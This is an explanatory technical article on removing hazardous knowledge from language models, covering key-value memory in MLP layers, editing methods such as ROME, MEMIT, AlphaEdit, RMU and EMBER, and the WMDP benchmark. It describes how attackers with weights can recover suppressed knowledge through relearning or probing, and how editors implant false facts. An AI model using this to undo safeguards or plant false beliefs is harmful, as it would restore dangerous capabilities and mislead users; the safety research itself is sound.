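# Editing retrieval keys versus stored values to remove hazardous knowledge from language models

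## How a language model recalls a fact, and how removing one is tested

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Researchers first studied it for privacy, so that a company could delete one person's data from a model without retraining it from scratch. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, researchers also try to remove knowledge of whole fields, including biology that could help someone build a weapon and security techniques that could help someone attack a computer network.

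A language model recalls a fact in two steps. A pattern in the input activates certain parts of the model, and those parts then add stored content that shapes the answer. A recognition-side edit stops the input from triggering the stored content, though the content may stay in the model. An output-side edit leaves the trigger working but changes or removes the content that it adds. Both kinds of edit change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. A harmless fact is enough to show where those weights are and what they do.

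### One fact on its way through the model

The correct next word after the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" is "basketball". In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) gave prompts of this form to Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

Pythia is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. This vector is the token's embedding. It is also the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Pythia 2.8B has 32 layers. Apart from some normalisation steps, layer ℓ does this at each position:

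$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + y^{\ell}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ comes from attention and $y^{\ell}$ from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Only attention moves information between positions, so it carries the information that "Michael" came before to the "Jordan" position. The MLP layer works on each position separately, turning the vector into many neuron activations and these into a new vector for the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, "of", into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If recall has worked, "basketball" has the highest probability.

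### The MLP layer as a memory

Nothing in the prompt mentions basketball, so the weights have to supply it. About two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights are in the MLP layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that such a layer works like a memory with keys and values:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(W_K x)^{\top} W_V = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

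Each neuron $i$ has incoming weights $k_i$, called key weights, which determine which inputs activate it. The product $k_i \cdot x$ is large when the input vector $x$ matches the key weights. A simple non-linearity $f$, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, converts this product into the neuron's coefficient, $m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$. The coefficient scales the neuron's outgoing weights $v_i$, called value weights. The layer's output is the sum of these scaled values, which is added to the residual stream.

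Suppose one neuron had a coefficient of 2 on "Michael Jordan" and 0 on "Babe Ruth", and its value pushed the answer towards "basketball". Changing $k_i$ to bring the coefficient for Jordan down to 0 would be a recognition-side edit. It would leave $v_i$ in place, and some other input might still activate it. Changing $v_i$ would be an output-side edit. The neuron would fire on Jordan as before but write a different value.

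Many newer models, such as Meta's LLaMA, have a gated MLP with three weight matrices instead of two. A gate and an up-projection both read $x$, and the layer multiplies their results neuron by neuron, so that $m_i = f(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)$. A down-projection then holds the values. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, treat the gate and up-projection together as the keys and their joint output as the coefficient, which leaves the sum above unchanged. (Attention has "keys" of its own, which are a different thing.)

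The evidence for this reading is fairly direct for the keys. Geva, Schuster and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys. For each key, they retrieved the 25 passages with the highest coefficients and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

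The values were harder to read. When the researchers translated each value into vocabulary scores, its top word matched the next word of the key's strongest example in at most about 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers. This was far above chance (0.0004%), but the match rate was close to zero in the lower ten layers. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it. So although the formula is exact, one neuron does not necessarily hold one fact. Because of this mixing, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which are trained to split a model's internal vectors into many features that are easier to interpret. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that the gain in interpretability may be modest.

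### Fact lookup and answer extraction

In Pythia, the sport first appears at the last token of the athlete's name. Nanda and colleagues found that the first two attention layers bring "Michael" to the "Jordan" position. MLP layers 2 to 6 (counting from zero) then turn the combined name into a vector from which a simple linear classifier can read the sport. This step, fact lookup, depends on the name and hardly at all on the text before it. Later, in answer extraction, a few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) copy the sport to the final position, where it raises the score of "basketball".

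*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), a broader study, had already found the same division. It tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. To measure lookup, the researchers took the 50 tokens scored highest by the vector at the subject's last position and calculated the share that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. This share rose to almost half in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

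During extraction, by contrast, 68.2% of prompts had at least one layer where attention wrote an update to the final position whose top word was already the model's answer. For MLP layers, the figure was 31.3%. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th among the tokens in the subject's vector. Lookup thus retrieves many attributes of Michael Jordan regardless of the question, and extraction selects the one that answers the prompt. An edit that only disrupts extraction could leave "basketball" in the vector for Jordan, where a differently worded question could still retrieve it.

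This account is well supported for simple facts about a named subject, but incomplete. Nanda and colleagues tried to explain lookup neuron by neuron and reported that they largely failed. They replaced the activation of one neuron at a time and measured the effect on the model's recall of several facts about Michael Jordan. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. One neuron fired more for baseball players, but it also fired on other text about sport.

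Some facts are stored outside the MLP layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. The balance may also vary by model family: *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but finds that Alibaba's Qwen models rely more on attention. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as a sum of several mechanisms. Removing a fact from one set of weights may therefore leave part of it in another.

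### Replacing, hiding and erasing

Knowledge editing replaces a model's answer, while unlearning removes it. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using the athletes from Nanda's study. In one editing task they trained models to answer "golf" for every basketball player, and in an unlearning task they tried to make the model lose the link between the athletes and their sport. The two overlap a good deal in practice, because a model has to output something, and a false answer is one way to displace a true one.

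Suppression leaves knowledge in the weights but unused, while erasure removes it. The two can look identical from the outside, since in both cases the model stops answering "basketball". Hong and colleagues examined models after common kinds of unlearning by fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) and concluded that the methods had changed how the models retrieved knowledge but had not truly altered the value vectors that stored it.

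### Forget sets, retain sets and two benchmarks

A test of unlearning needs a forget set, the data whose knowledge should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which behaviour should stay the same. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) could train such a model for comparison because they used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. They used 10% as the forget set and 90% as the retain set, and trained the reference model on the retain set alone.

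This is expensive to do for biology or hacking, which a model learns about from all over its original training data. Researchers use benchmarks instead, usually the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry). Each has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and a model that has lost the knowledge should score close to that. Experts wrote the questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing the test would not spread the most dangerous information. A score on multiple-choice questions does not directly establish that a model could help with an attack, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes for the chemistry part.

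Li and colleagues wanted methods that remove a whole area of knowledge from limited samples, so their forget set consists of biology papers from the database PubMed and passages on security from the code-hosting site GitHub, rather than the questions themselves. For the retain set they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses the WMDP documents and Wikitext, and reports accuracy on the biology and cyber questions.

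That paper also reports the other standard measure, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, reports 15,908 questions across 57 subjects, with 14,079 of them in the test set. MMLU is used here to detect collateral damage, the loss of knowledge or ability that the edit was not meant to affect.

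Either score alone can be misleading. In early experiments by Li and colleagues, an existing method called LLMU lowered the biology score of the open model Zephyr-7B only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while MMLU, which should have held steady, fell further, from 58.5% to 45.2%. A steady MMLU average can also hide damage to neighbouring subjects. Because it covers 57 subjects, a model could drop to guessing on virology and lose no more than about a point overall.

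As training continues, most methods also improve one score while worsening the other, so a comparison at an arbitrary stopping point can favour whichever method happened to be stopped at a good time. Lee and colleagues therefore compare methods when each has kept 95% of the model's original general performance.

### Who is trying to get the knowledge back

Whether it is enough to suppress knowledge without removing it from the weights depends on the attacker. An attacker who can only send prompts, through a chat window or a programming interface, sees the model's text and perhaps its scores for possible next tokens. They can rephrase a question, switch languages or try to trick the model out of a refusal. Suppression is enough against this attacker if no prompt brings the knowledge out.

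An attacker who holds the weights has many more options. They can read the residual stream directly, train a classifier on it to pick out answers that the model no longer gives, switch neurons back on, or train the model further. Fine-tuning an unlearned model to see how much of the removed knowledge returns is called a relearning attack. Researchers also use this attack as a test, but the result is ambiguous if the training data contains the tested facts, because the model may have learned them again from that data. Disjoint relearning avoids this problem by training on some of the removed facts and testing on others. Guo and colleagues, for instance, retrained their edited models on half of the edited facts and tested them on the other half. If the untrained half also returns, the model must still have been storing something about it.

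Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, which gives those customers an intermediate level of access. The company can still screen requests and close accounts. Li and colleagues, who presented unlearning mainly as a protection for closed models, suggested giving the public the unlearned version and reserving the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

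None of that works once a developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download a copy, remove any filters around it and fine-tune it in private, and the developer cannot take it back. Any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves. The knowledge at stake is considerable. On WMDP's biology questions, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) measured 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 83.2% for Qwen3-Coder, all free to download.

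## What counts as a key and what counts as a value

If a protection has to be in the weights, it matters which weights a method changes and how the change affects the memory. Researchers describe this with the terms "key" and "value", but they use them in different senses. The terms can refer to the weights of a single neuron, to the vectors that enter and leave a single matrix or, more loosely, to whole stages of the network. The same edit can therefore be on the key side in one sense and on the value side in another.

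### A toy neuron

Suppose a neuron reads a vector of two numbers. Its key weights are (1, 0.5), its value is 2 and its non-linearity is ReLU, so it adds $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 0.5x_2)$ to the score of "basketball". The neuron receives (1, 0) for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", (0.8, 0.6) for a paraphrase, and (0, 1) for an unrelated prompt whose answer should not change. For the paraphrase, the coefficient is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the neuron adds 2.2 to the score.

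| Input | Original contribution | Value set to 0 | Key set to (−0.1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Unrelated prompt (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The value edit removes the neuron's contribution to both the paraphrase, even if nobody anticipated it, and the unrelated prompt. The key edit doesn't affect the unrelated prompt, but a fifth of the neuron's original contribution remains on the paraphrase.

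This key edit misses the paraphrase because it is narrow. A wider edit, which sets the key to (−0.4, 0.5), reduces the contribution to 0 for both the prompt and the paraphrase and still leaves it at 1.0 for the unrelated prompt. However, it also reduces the contribution for an input of (0.6, 0.8) from 2.0 to 0.32, whether or not that input relates to Jordan. Editing a single value can't be made narrower or wider in this way, because it scales all the contributions by the same factor.

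Adding a second neuron removes that restriction. It has key weights (0, 1) and an initial value of 0, and its coefficients on the three inputs are 0, 0.6 and 1. Changing the first neuron's value from 2 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1, with the keys left alone, makes their combined contribution 0 on the prompt, 0.6 on the paraphrase and 1.0 on the unrelated prompt. This is close to the result of the narrow key edit. In a real layer, many neurons are active at once, so value edits can be much more selective than in the one-neuron example. Real values are also vectors, and an edit can remove one direction from a value and keep the rest. A real fact may also depend on several layers, while the toy model has only one.

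### Three senses of the words

In Geva and colleagues' terminology, the single toy neuron's key is (1, 0.5) and its value is 2. Both are weights, so after training they are the same for every input.

The literature on knowledge editing mostly means something else. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which replaces one fact with another by changing one matrix. They treat the down-projection $W$ on its own as the memory. The key is the vector of coefficients that enters it, and the value is the vector that comes out:

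$$k^{\text{edit}} = (m_1, \dots, m_n), \qquad v^{\text{edit}} = W k^{\text{edit}} = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

Meng and colleagues note that this differs from the per-neuron view. The toy neuron now has a key of 1.0 and a value of 2.0 on the prompt, and a key of 1.1 and a value of 2.2 on the paraphrase. This kind of key depends on the input and is not stored in the weights. To get a single key for a subject such as the Space Needle, the researchers put short random passages before the name and average the coefficients at its last token. *MuEdit* (2026) still uses these definitions and extends them to gated MLPs, where the gated transformation produces the key.

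Overwriting one value in this sense means changing the value weights of very many neurons. ROME adds a simple matrix to $W$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda u^{\top}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the direction the output has to move, and $u$ is a vector calculated from the subject's key. Column $i$ of $W$ holds the value weights $v_i$, so each $v_i$ changes by $u_i\Lambda$. All the values move along the same line by different amounts, and the key weights don't change.

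Almost any successful edit to a layer changes its "value" in the editing sense. For example, changing the toy neuron's key weights also lowers its output on the prompt from 2.0 to 0. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, summarise this family of methods as finding the right key-value pair and overwriting the value. Their description is unambiguous only because they also say which matrix changes.

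Some works mix the senses. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* uses $W_K$ for the key weights and, in the same passage, calls the activations keys. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) calls the input of the MLP the key, although the method changes the output matrix. (The "key deletion" in *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) is something else again: deleting entries from an external memory in a vision model.)

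The stage sense is about where in the network an edit acts. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for the important places. They ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's embeddings so that it would probably fail. They restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. MLP layers mattered most at this early site, while attention mattered more at a late site, the last token of the prompt. The early site corresponds to fact lookup, which is the key side in this sense, and the late site corresponds to answer extraction, which is the value side.

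This standard reverses ROME's classification. ROME edits value weights and overwrites a value in the editing sense, but it acts in a middle layer, during fact lookup. Conversely, Hong and colleagues traced most of the effect of two fine-tuning methods to changed coefficients in the last few layers. These changes are on the key side of the neuron but occur in the extraction stage.

### A test by function

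A more useful test is what the edit does to the memory. Run the same input through the original and the edited model, and ask whether the input still triggers the memory and what the memory then writes. "The memory" here means the neurons that supplied the unwanted content in the original model. Suppose one of them has coefficient $m$ and value $v$ before the edit, and $m'$ and $v'$ after it. The change in what it writes splits exactly into two parts:

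$$m'v' - mv = (m' - m)\,v + m'\,(v' - v)$$

The first part comes from the trigger and the second from the content. When the toy neuron's key changes to (−0.1, 0.5), its coefficient on the paraphrase falls from 1.1 to 0.22. The first part is −1.76 and the second is 0, so this is a recognition-side edit. When its value changes to 0, the first part is 0 and the second is −2.2, so this is an output-side edit. If the new coefficient is 0, the second part is 0 however the value has changed, which is correct because a value that the input does not trigger adds nothing to the output.

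An edit can stop a neuron from activating without changing its key weights. The neuron's coefficient also depends on its input vector, and everything earlier in the model contributes to that vector. An edit that disrupts recognition can therefore be in an earlier MLP layer, in attention or in the embeddings.

In a real model, these sums run over many neurons, and researchers rarely know exactly which ones hold a fact. A practical alternative is to restore parts of the original model. Hong and colleagues put the original coefficients, value weights and attention outputs back into unlearned models, one kind at a time, and measured how much of the original behaviour returned. The edit had changed the content if restoring the value weights brings the answer back, and it had probably interfered with the trigger if restoring the coefficients does. The second inference is weaker because the restored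 coefficients come from a run of the original model and may carry part of the answer.

An edit can also change the model's answer even though the input still triggers the memory and the memory still writes the same content. In that case, the edit acts on something other than the key or the value, such as answer extraction.

Whether an edit is recognition-side or output-side depends on which memory is being considered. Changing one layer's output also changes the input to every later layer, so the same edit can be output-side for the neurons it alters and recognition-side for later neurons. For unlearning, the relevant memory is the one that stores the knowledge to be removed.

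### Hard cases

The table applies the test to six kinds of edit. Four of them change the down-projection matrix but do not all affect the stored knowledge in the same way.

| Edit | Weights changed | Effect on the memory | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a fact (ROME) | Down-projection | The input triggers it, but it writes a new attribute | Output |
| Mapping a subject to a neutral output | Down-projection | The input triggers it, but it writes a neutral vector | Output |
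| Scrambling hazardous contexts (RMU) | Down-projections in early layers | Edited neurons write a random vector, and later memories receive scrambled input | Output where edited, recognition in later layers |
| Redirecting one concept to another | Down-projection | Later layers look up a different subject | Recognition |
| Removing a concept from token embeddings | Embedding table | MLP memories lose part of their trigger, and the embeddings lose content | Mainly recognition |
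| Adding a refusal | Depends on the fine-tuning | The memory may work as before | Possibly neither |

*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest output-side case. It collects the coefficients that a model produces on the subjects it should forget, then changes only the down-projection so that those coefficients lead to a neutral output, such as the representation of the end-of-text marker. It multiplies the down-projection matrix by another matrix $D$, which turns every value $v_i$ into $Dv_i$ and leaves the coefficients in that layer unchanged. $D$ is also chosen so that its output has no component along the old outputs for any input, including untested paraphrases. This resembles setting the toy neuron's value to 0, and it carries the same risk for other inputs that used those directions.

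RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is harder to place. Li and colleagues introduced it together with WMDP. It fine-tunes a model so that hazardous text pushes the residual stream at some layer $\ell$ towards a fixed random vector, while ordinary text leaves the stream where it was:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

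In this loss, $h$ is the edited model's vector at layer $\ell$ and $h_0$ is the original model's. The random direction is $u$, $c$ sets how far the stream should move along it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. Li and colleagues update only layers $\ell-2$ to $\ell$, with $\ell = 7$ for Zephyr-7B. They report focusing on the MLPs but do not name which MLP matrix they update. An informal research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, reports that the code changes only the neurons' outgoing weights.

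The settings of a publicly released model fit this. *gemma-2-2b-it-rmu-golf*, listed by shirasko on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is a version of a small Google model made to forget golf using RMU. Its settings specify layers 6 to 8 and one parameter number, 6. Counting from zero in the usual order, the four attention matrices come first, then the gate and the up-projection, so number 6 should be the down-projection.

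RMU thus changes value weights and leaves key weights fixed, so it can scramble hazardous text and spare ordinary text only if the neurons already respond differently to the two. The note's hypothesis is that neurons which fire in hazardous contexts continue to do so and write junk into the residual stream, but preliminary experiments to check this were inconclusive. The loss still requires some distinction of this kind, which makes RMU an output-side edit for the neurons it alters.

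For memories in later layers, the effect is closer to a recognition-side edit. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analyse RMU on the assumption that the vector for every token of a hazardous text ends up at $cu$ plus a small error. Ignoring normalisation and attention, a neuron in the next layer would then have a coefficient of about $f(k_i \cdot cu)$ for every hazardous question, so its coefficient would no longer distinguish one question from another. In their measurements on Zephyr-7B, the vectors pointed almost exactly along $u$ when $c$ was large. One of RMU's creators, in a comment on the note, was unsure whether to call the method unlearning or a robust kind of refusal.

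Concept redirection uses nearly the same algebra as ROME but has a different effect. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) change a down-projection so that the residual stream at "Stephen King" resembles the one at "Donald Trump", and later layers retrieve facts about Trump instead. The edited neurons fire as before but write a different output. The facts about King stored in later layers, perhaps including his year of birth, remain in the weights without their usual trigger. For those facts, this is a recognition-side edit, even though it changes only value weights.

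ROME, by contrast, is designed to preserve recognition of the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it searches for an output vector that makes "Paris" likely while keeping the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. If this works, the model still recognizes the Space Needle but retrieves a different location for it. Whether an edit counts as a key edit or a value edit therefore depends on how later layers respond to the new vector, not only on which matrix the edit changes or the stage at which it acts.

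Token embeddings have no separate key and value weights, and either term could describe them. An embedding is stored content, but it is also the beginning of the input that triggers the MLP layers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that embeddings hold a nontrivial part of a model's knowledge. Their method, EMBER, finds directions shared by small groups of tokens, as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand" might be. It subtracts the directions that belong to the unwanted concept, changing the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary per concept.

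The tests of EMBER covered 18 concepts, using questions with four options. On its own, EMBER left accuracy about the unwanted concept at 49.4% for Gemma-2-2B and 45.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Adding noise to the same embeddings left accuracy at 62.2% and 76.9%, so disturbing the tokens is not enough to explain EMBER's effect, and it matters which directions the edit removes. This comparison cannot separate a lost trigger from lost content, because both would lower accuracy. EMBER is a recognition-side edit for facts in the MLP layers, because it changes the input to those layers but not their weights, and an output-side edit for any knowledge that the embeddings themselves held.

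Rejection tuning may leave the memory unchanged. Developers fine-tune a model on questions and answers so that it is more likely to give replies such as "I don't know". The model has to recognise the subject to refuse, much as RMU depends on recognising hazardous text. But RMU disrupts the vectors that later lookups depend on, whereas a refusal only has to change the reply. Another comment on the RMU note compares refusal to an implicit classifier in front of a model that still has the capability. On that account, "Michael Jordan" still triggers the memory and the memory still writes "basketball", but the model answers "I don't know".

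Fine-tuning could also weaken the lookup itself, so each refusal has to be tested separately. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that much of the knowledge often survives fine-tuning. After rejection tuning, the probability that Llama 3 assigned to correct answers fell sharply on direct questions but hardly at all when the model chose from a list of options.

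## Editing the output of a stored memory

The argument for output-side edits assumes that a fact's content sits in the value weights and that no prompt can make a model produce content it no longer has. If both assumptions hold, developers should focus more on removing the content than on blocking its trigger. A recognition-side edit has to cover every wording, language and trick that could reach the memory, while removing the content would work against all of them.

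The first premise is only roughly right, because attention heads and token embeddings also store some facts. The second is nearly a truism, so much depends on whether an edit has actually removed the content. The argument also needs a third premise, that one fact's content can be removed without removing other content. The best-known output-side methods test both whether the content is gone and whether other content survives, although they overwrite content and were not designed to remove it.

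### Overwriting one fact

ROME changes a down-projection $W$ so that a subject's key $k_*$ (here, its vector of coefficients) retrieves a new output $v_*$. To derive the change, Meng and colleagues assume that training has already solved a least-squares problem. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys in the memory and the columns of $V$ their outputs. If $W$ is the matrix that brings $WK$ as close as possible to $V$, then

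$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

The edited matrix $\hat{W}$ should fit the old pairs as well as it can while producing exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$. Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimising something under an exact condition, add one term to the equation:

$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$ gives the update, and the condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$:

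$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the desired output and the current one. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The formula also gives the effect on every other input. For a different key $k$, the layer's output changes by

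$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \Lambda\,(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k) = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction on the right measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key with no overlap. An input whose key has a fraction of 0.3 receives 30% of an edit meant for a different key, so the damage grows in proportion to the overlap.

Suppose that Michael Jordan's key $k_*$ is (1, 1) and Kobe Bryant's is (1, 0). Many stored keys use the first coordinate, so let $C$ have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.25, 1), and its dot product is 1.25 with Jordan's key and 0.25 with Bryant's. Bryant's output therefore receives 20% of the edit, compared with 50% without $C$. Using $C$ reduces the edit's effect on keys in heavily used directions, but increases it from 50% to 80% for an unusual key such as (0, 1).

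Overlap also makes an edit work on a paraphrase. A reworded question about Jordan should produce a key close to $k_*$, and the closer it is, the more the edit carries over. A question about Bryant should produce a key with little overlap. If the keys for a paraphrase and a neighbouring fact overlap equally with $k_*$, ROME has to change both outputs by the same amount.

The keys seem to be separated well enough for single edits. Meng and colleagues wrote 7,500 false facts from the CounterFact dataset into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After editing, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases on the original prompt and 96.4% on paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure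 to 40.4%.

ROME is a narrow way to remove knowledge, though, because each edit works in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location does not change the separately stored association from Seattle's iconic landmark to the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues also warn that an edited model will produce plausible new claims that are probably false.

### Many facts at once

A field such as virology contains thousands of facts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME into MEMIT, which writes a large batch of facts together. Their running example happens to be a request to make Michael Jordan play baseball. MEMIT gives up ROME's exact condition and looks for the best compromise between old and new pairs:

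$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys to edit, those of $M_1$ are their new outputs, and $R$ holds the gaps between the new outputs and the current ones. $C_0$ takes the place of $C$ and includes a factor (typically 15,000) that sets how much weight the old facts get relative to the new ones. For any other key $k$, the disturbance $\Delta k$ is now a weighted sum of all the gaps in $R$, so each edited fact can add a little damage.

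MEMIT also spreads its edits over several layers, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after layer 8 for the model to output the new fact. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after editing each layer, because each edit changes the keys in later layers. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, from October 2026, still treats MEMIT as the representative method of its kind.

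After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% on paraphrases. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, gave it 21.0% of the time. With MEMIT, accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%, but the test picks those facts at random and so could miss damage concentrated on particular subjects. In their ROME paper, Meng and colleagues had already noted that damage mostly falls on neighbouring subjects, as the overlap formula predicts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested neighbours directly while applying up to 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J one after another, and found that accuracy on them declined continuously. The model also lost some of its earlier edits, though only a little over a third as many as with ROME.

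### Protecting the other keys

If damage comes from overlap, one remedy is to forbid overlap with the keys that matter. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$ and allows only updates with $\Delta K_0 = 0$. The layer's output for those keys then does not change, since $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$. Such updates use only the null space of the preserved keys, the directions in which those keys have no component. To find it, *AlphaEdit* calculates how large a component the preserved keys have in each direction, discards the directions where it is significant, and builds a matrix $P$ that projects any vector onto the remaining directions.

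For a single new fact with no earlier edits, their solution reduces to a formula much like ROME's:

$$\Delta k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}Pk}{1 + k_*^{\top}Pk_*}$$

AlphaEdit leaves the output for a preserved key unchanged, because $Pk = 0$. However, if the edited key lies almost entirely in preserved directions, $Pk_*$ is close to zero and the edit does almost nothing. AlphaEdit can therefore edit an unwanted fact without disturbing its neighbours only to the extent that its key lies outside the preserved directions. In the toy example, if every preserved key lay along the first coordinate, Bryant's output would stay fixed and Jordan's would move only halfway to its target.

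The guarantee is also approximate in practice. Few directions are completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, the measure of use, is no more than 0.01. The 100,000 facts are also only a sample of what a model stores. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in successive batches, AlphaEdit gave the new answer in 98.9% of cases against 65.7% for MEMIT. But accuracy on neighbouring facts still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. (With MEMIT, it fell to 51.6%.)

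Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these results and then extended the editing to 10,000 facts. The protection held through 3,000 edits and weakened after about 5,000. The method's advantage also varied across newer model families, including Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. In models that started out capable, large numbers of edits impaired general ability and refusal of unsafe requests, which would work against an edit meant to make a model safer.

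### Using the editors to forget

An editor can be used for unlearning by choosing a new output that contains no information. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, used MEMIT to map each unwanted fact to the end-of-text marker. They compared this with their own method, LAW, which sets no new target. LAW is designed to change the outputs of the unwanted keys as much as possible while limiting the change for keys in general. In effect, it directs the disturbance that ROME tries to avoid at the facts to be forgotten.

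The table gives the share of known facts that GPT-J could still complete after each method, in three datasets.

| Dataset | Facts known before | Still known after MEMIT | Still known after LAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 1,951 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| CounterFact | 5,702 | 20.6% | 3.1% |
| Wikipedia facts | 40,182 | 25.4% | 13.9% |

Average accuracy on three tests of language and reasoning fell only slightly, from 65.6% to no lower than 64.4% with MEMIT and 63.9% with LAW. However, LAW depends on MEMIT for its starting point. When Wang and colleagues started LAW from random numbers on the smaller GPT-2 XL, 88.5% of the zsRE facts remained, compared with 0.1% when they started it from MEMIT with the same limit on side effects. LAW also doesn't control what the model outputs in place of a removed fact, which may be a wrong answer that sounds right.

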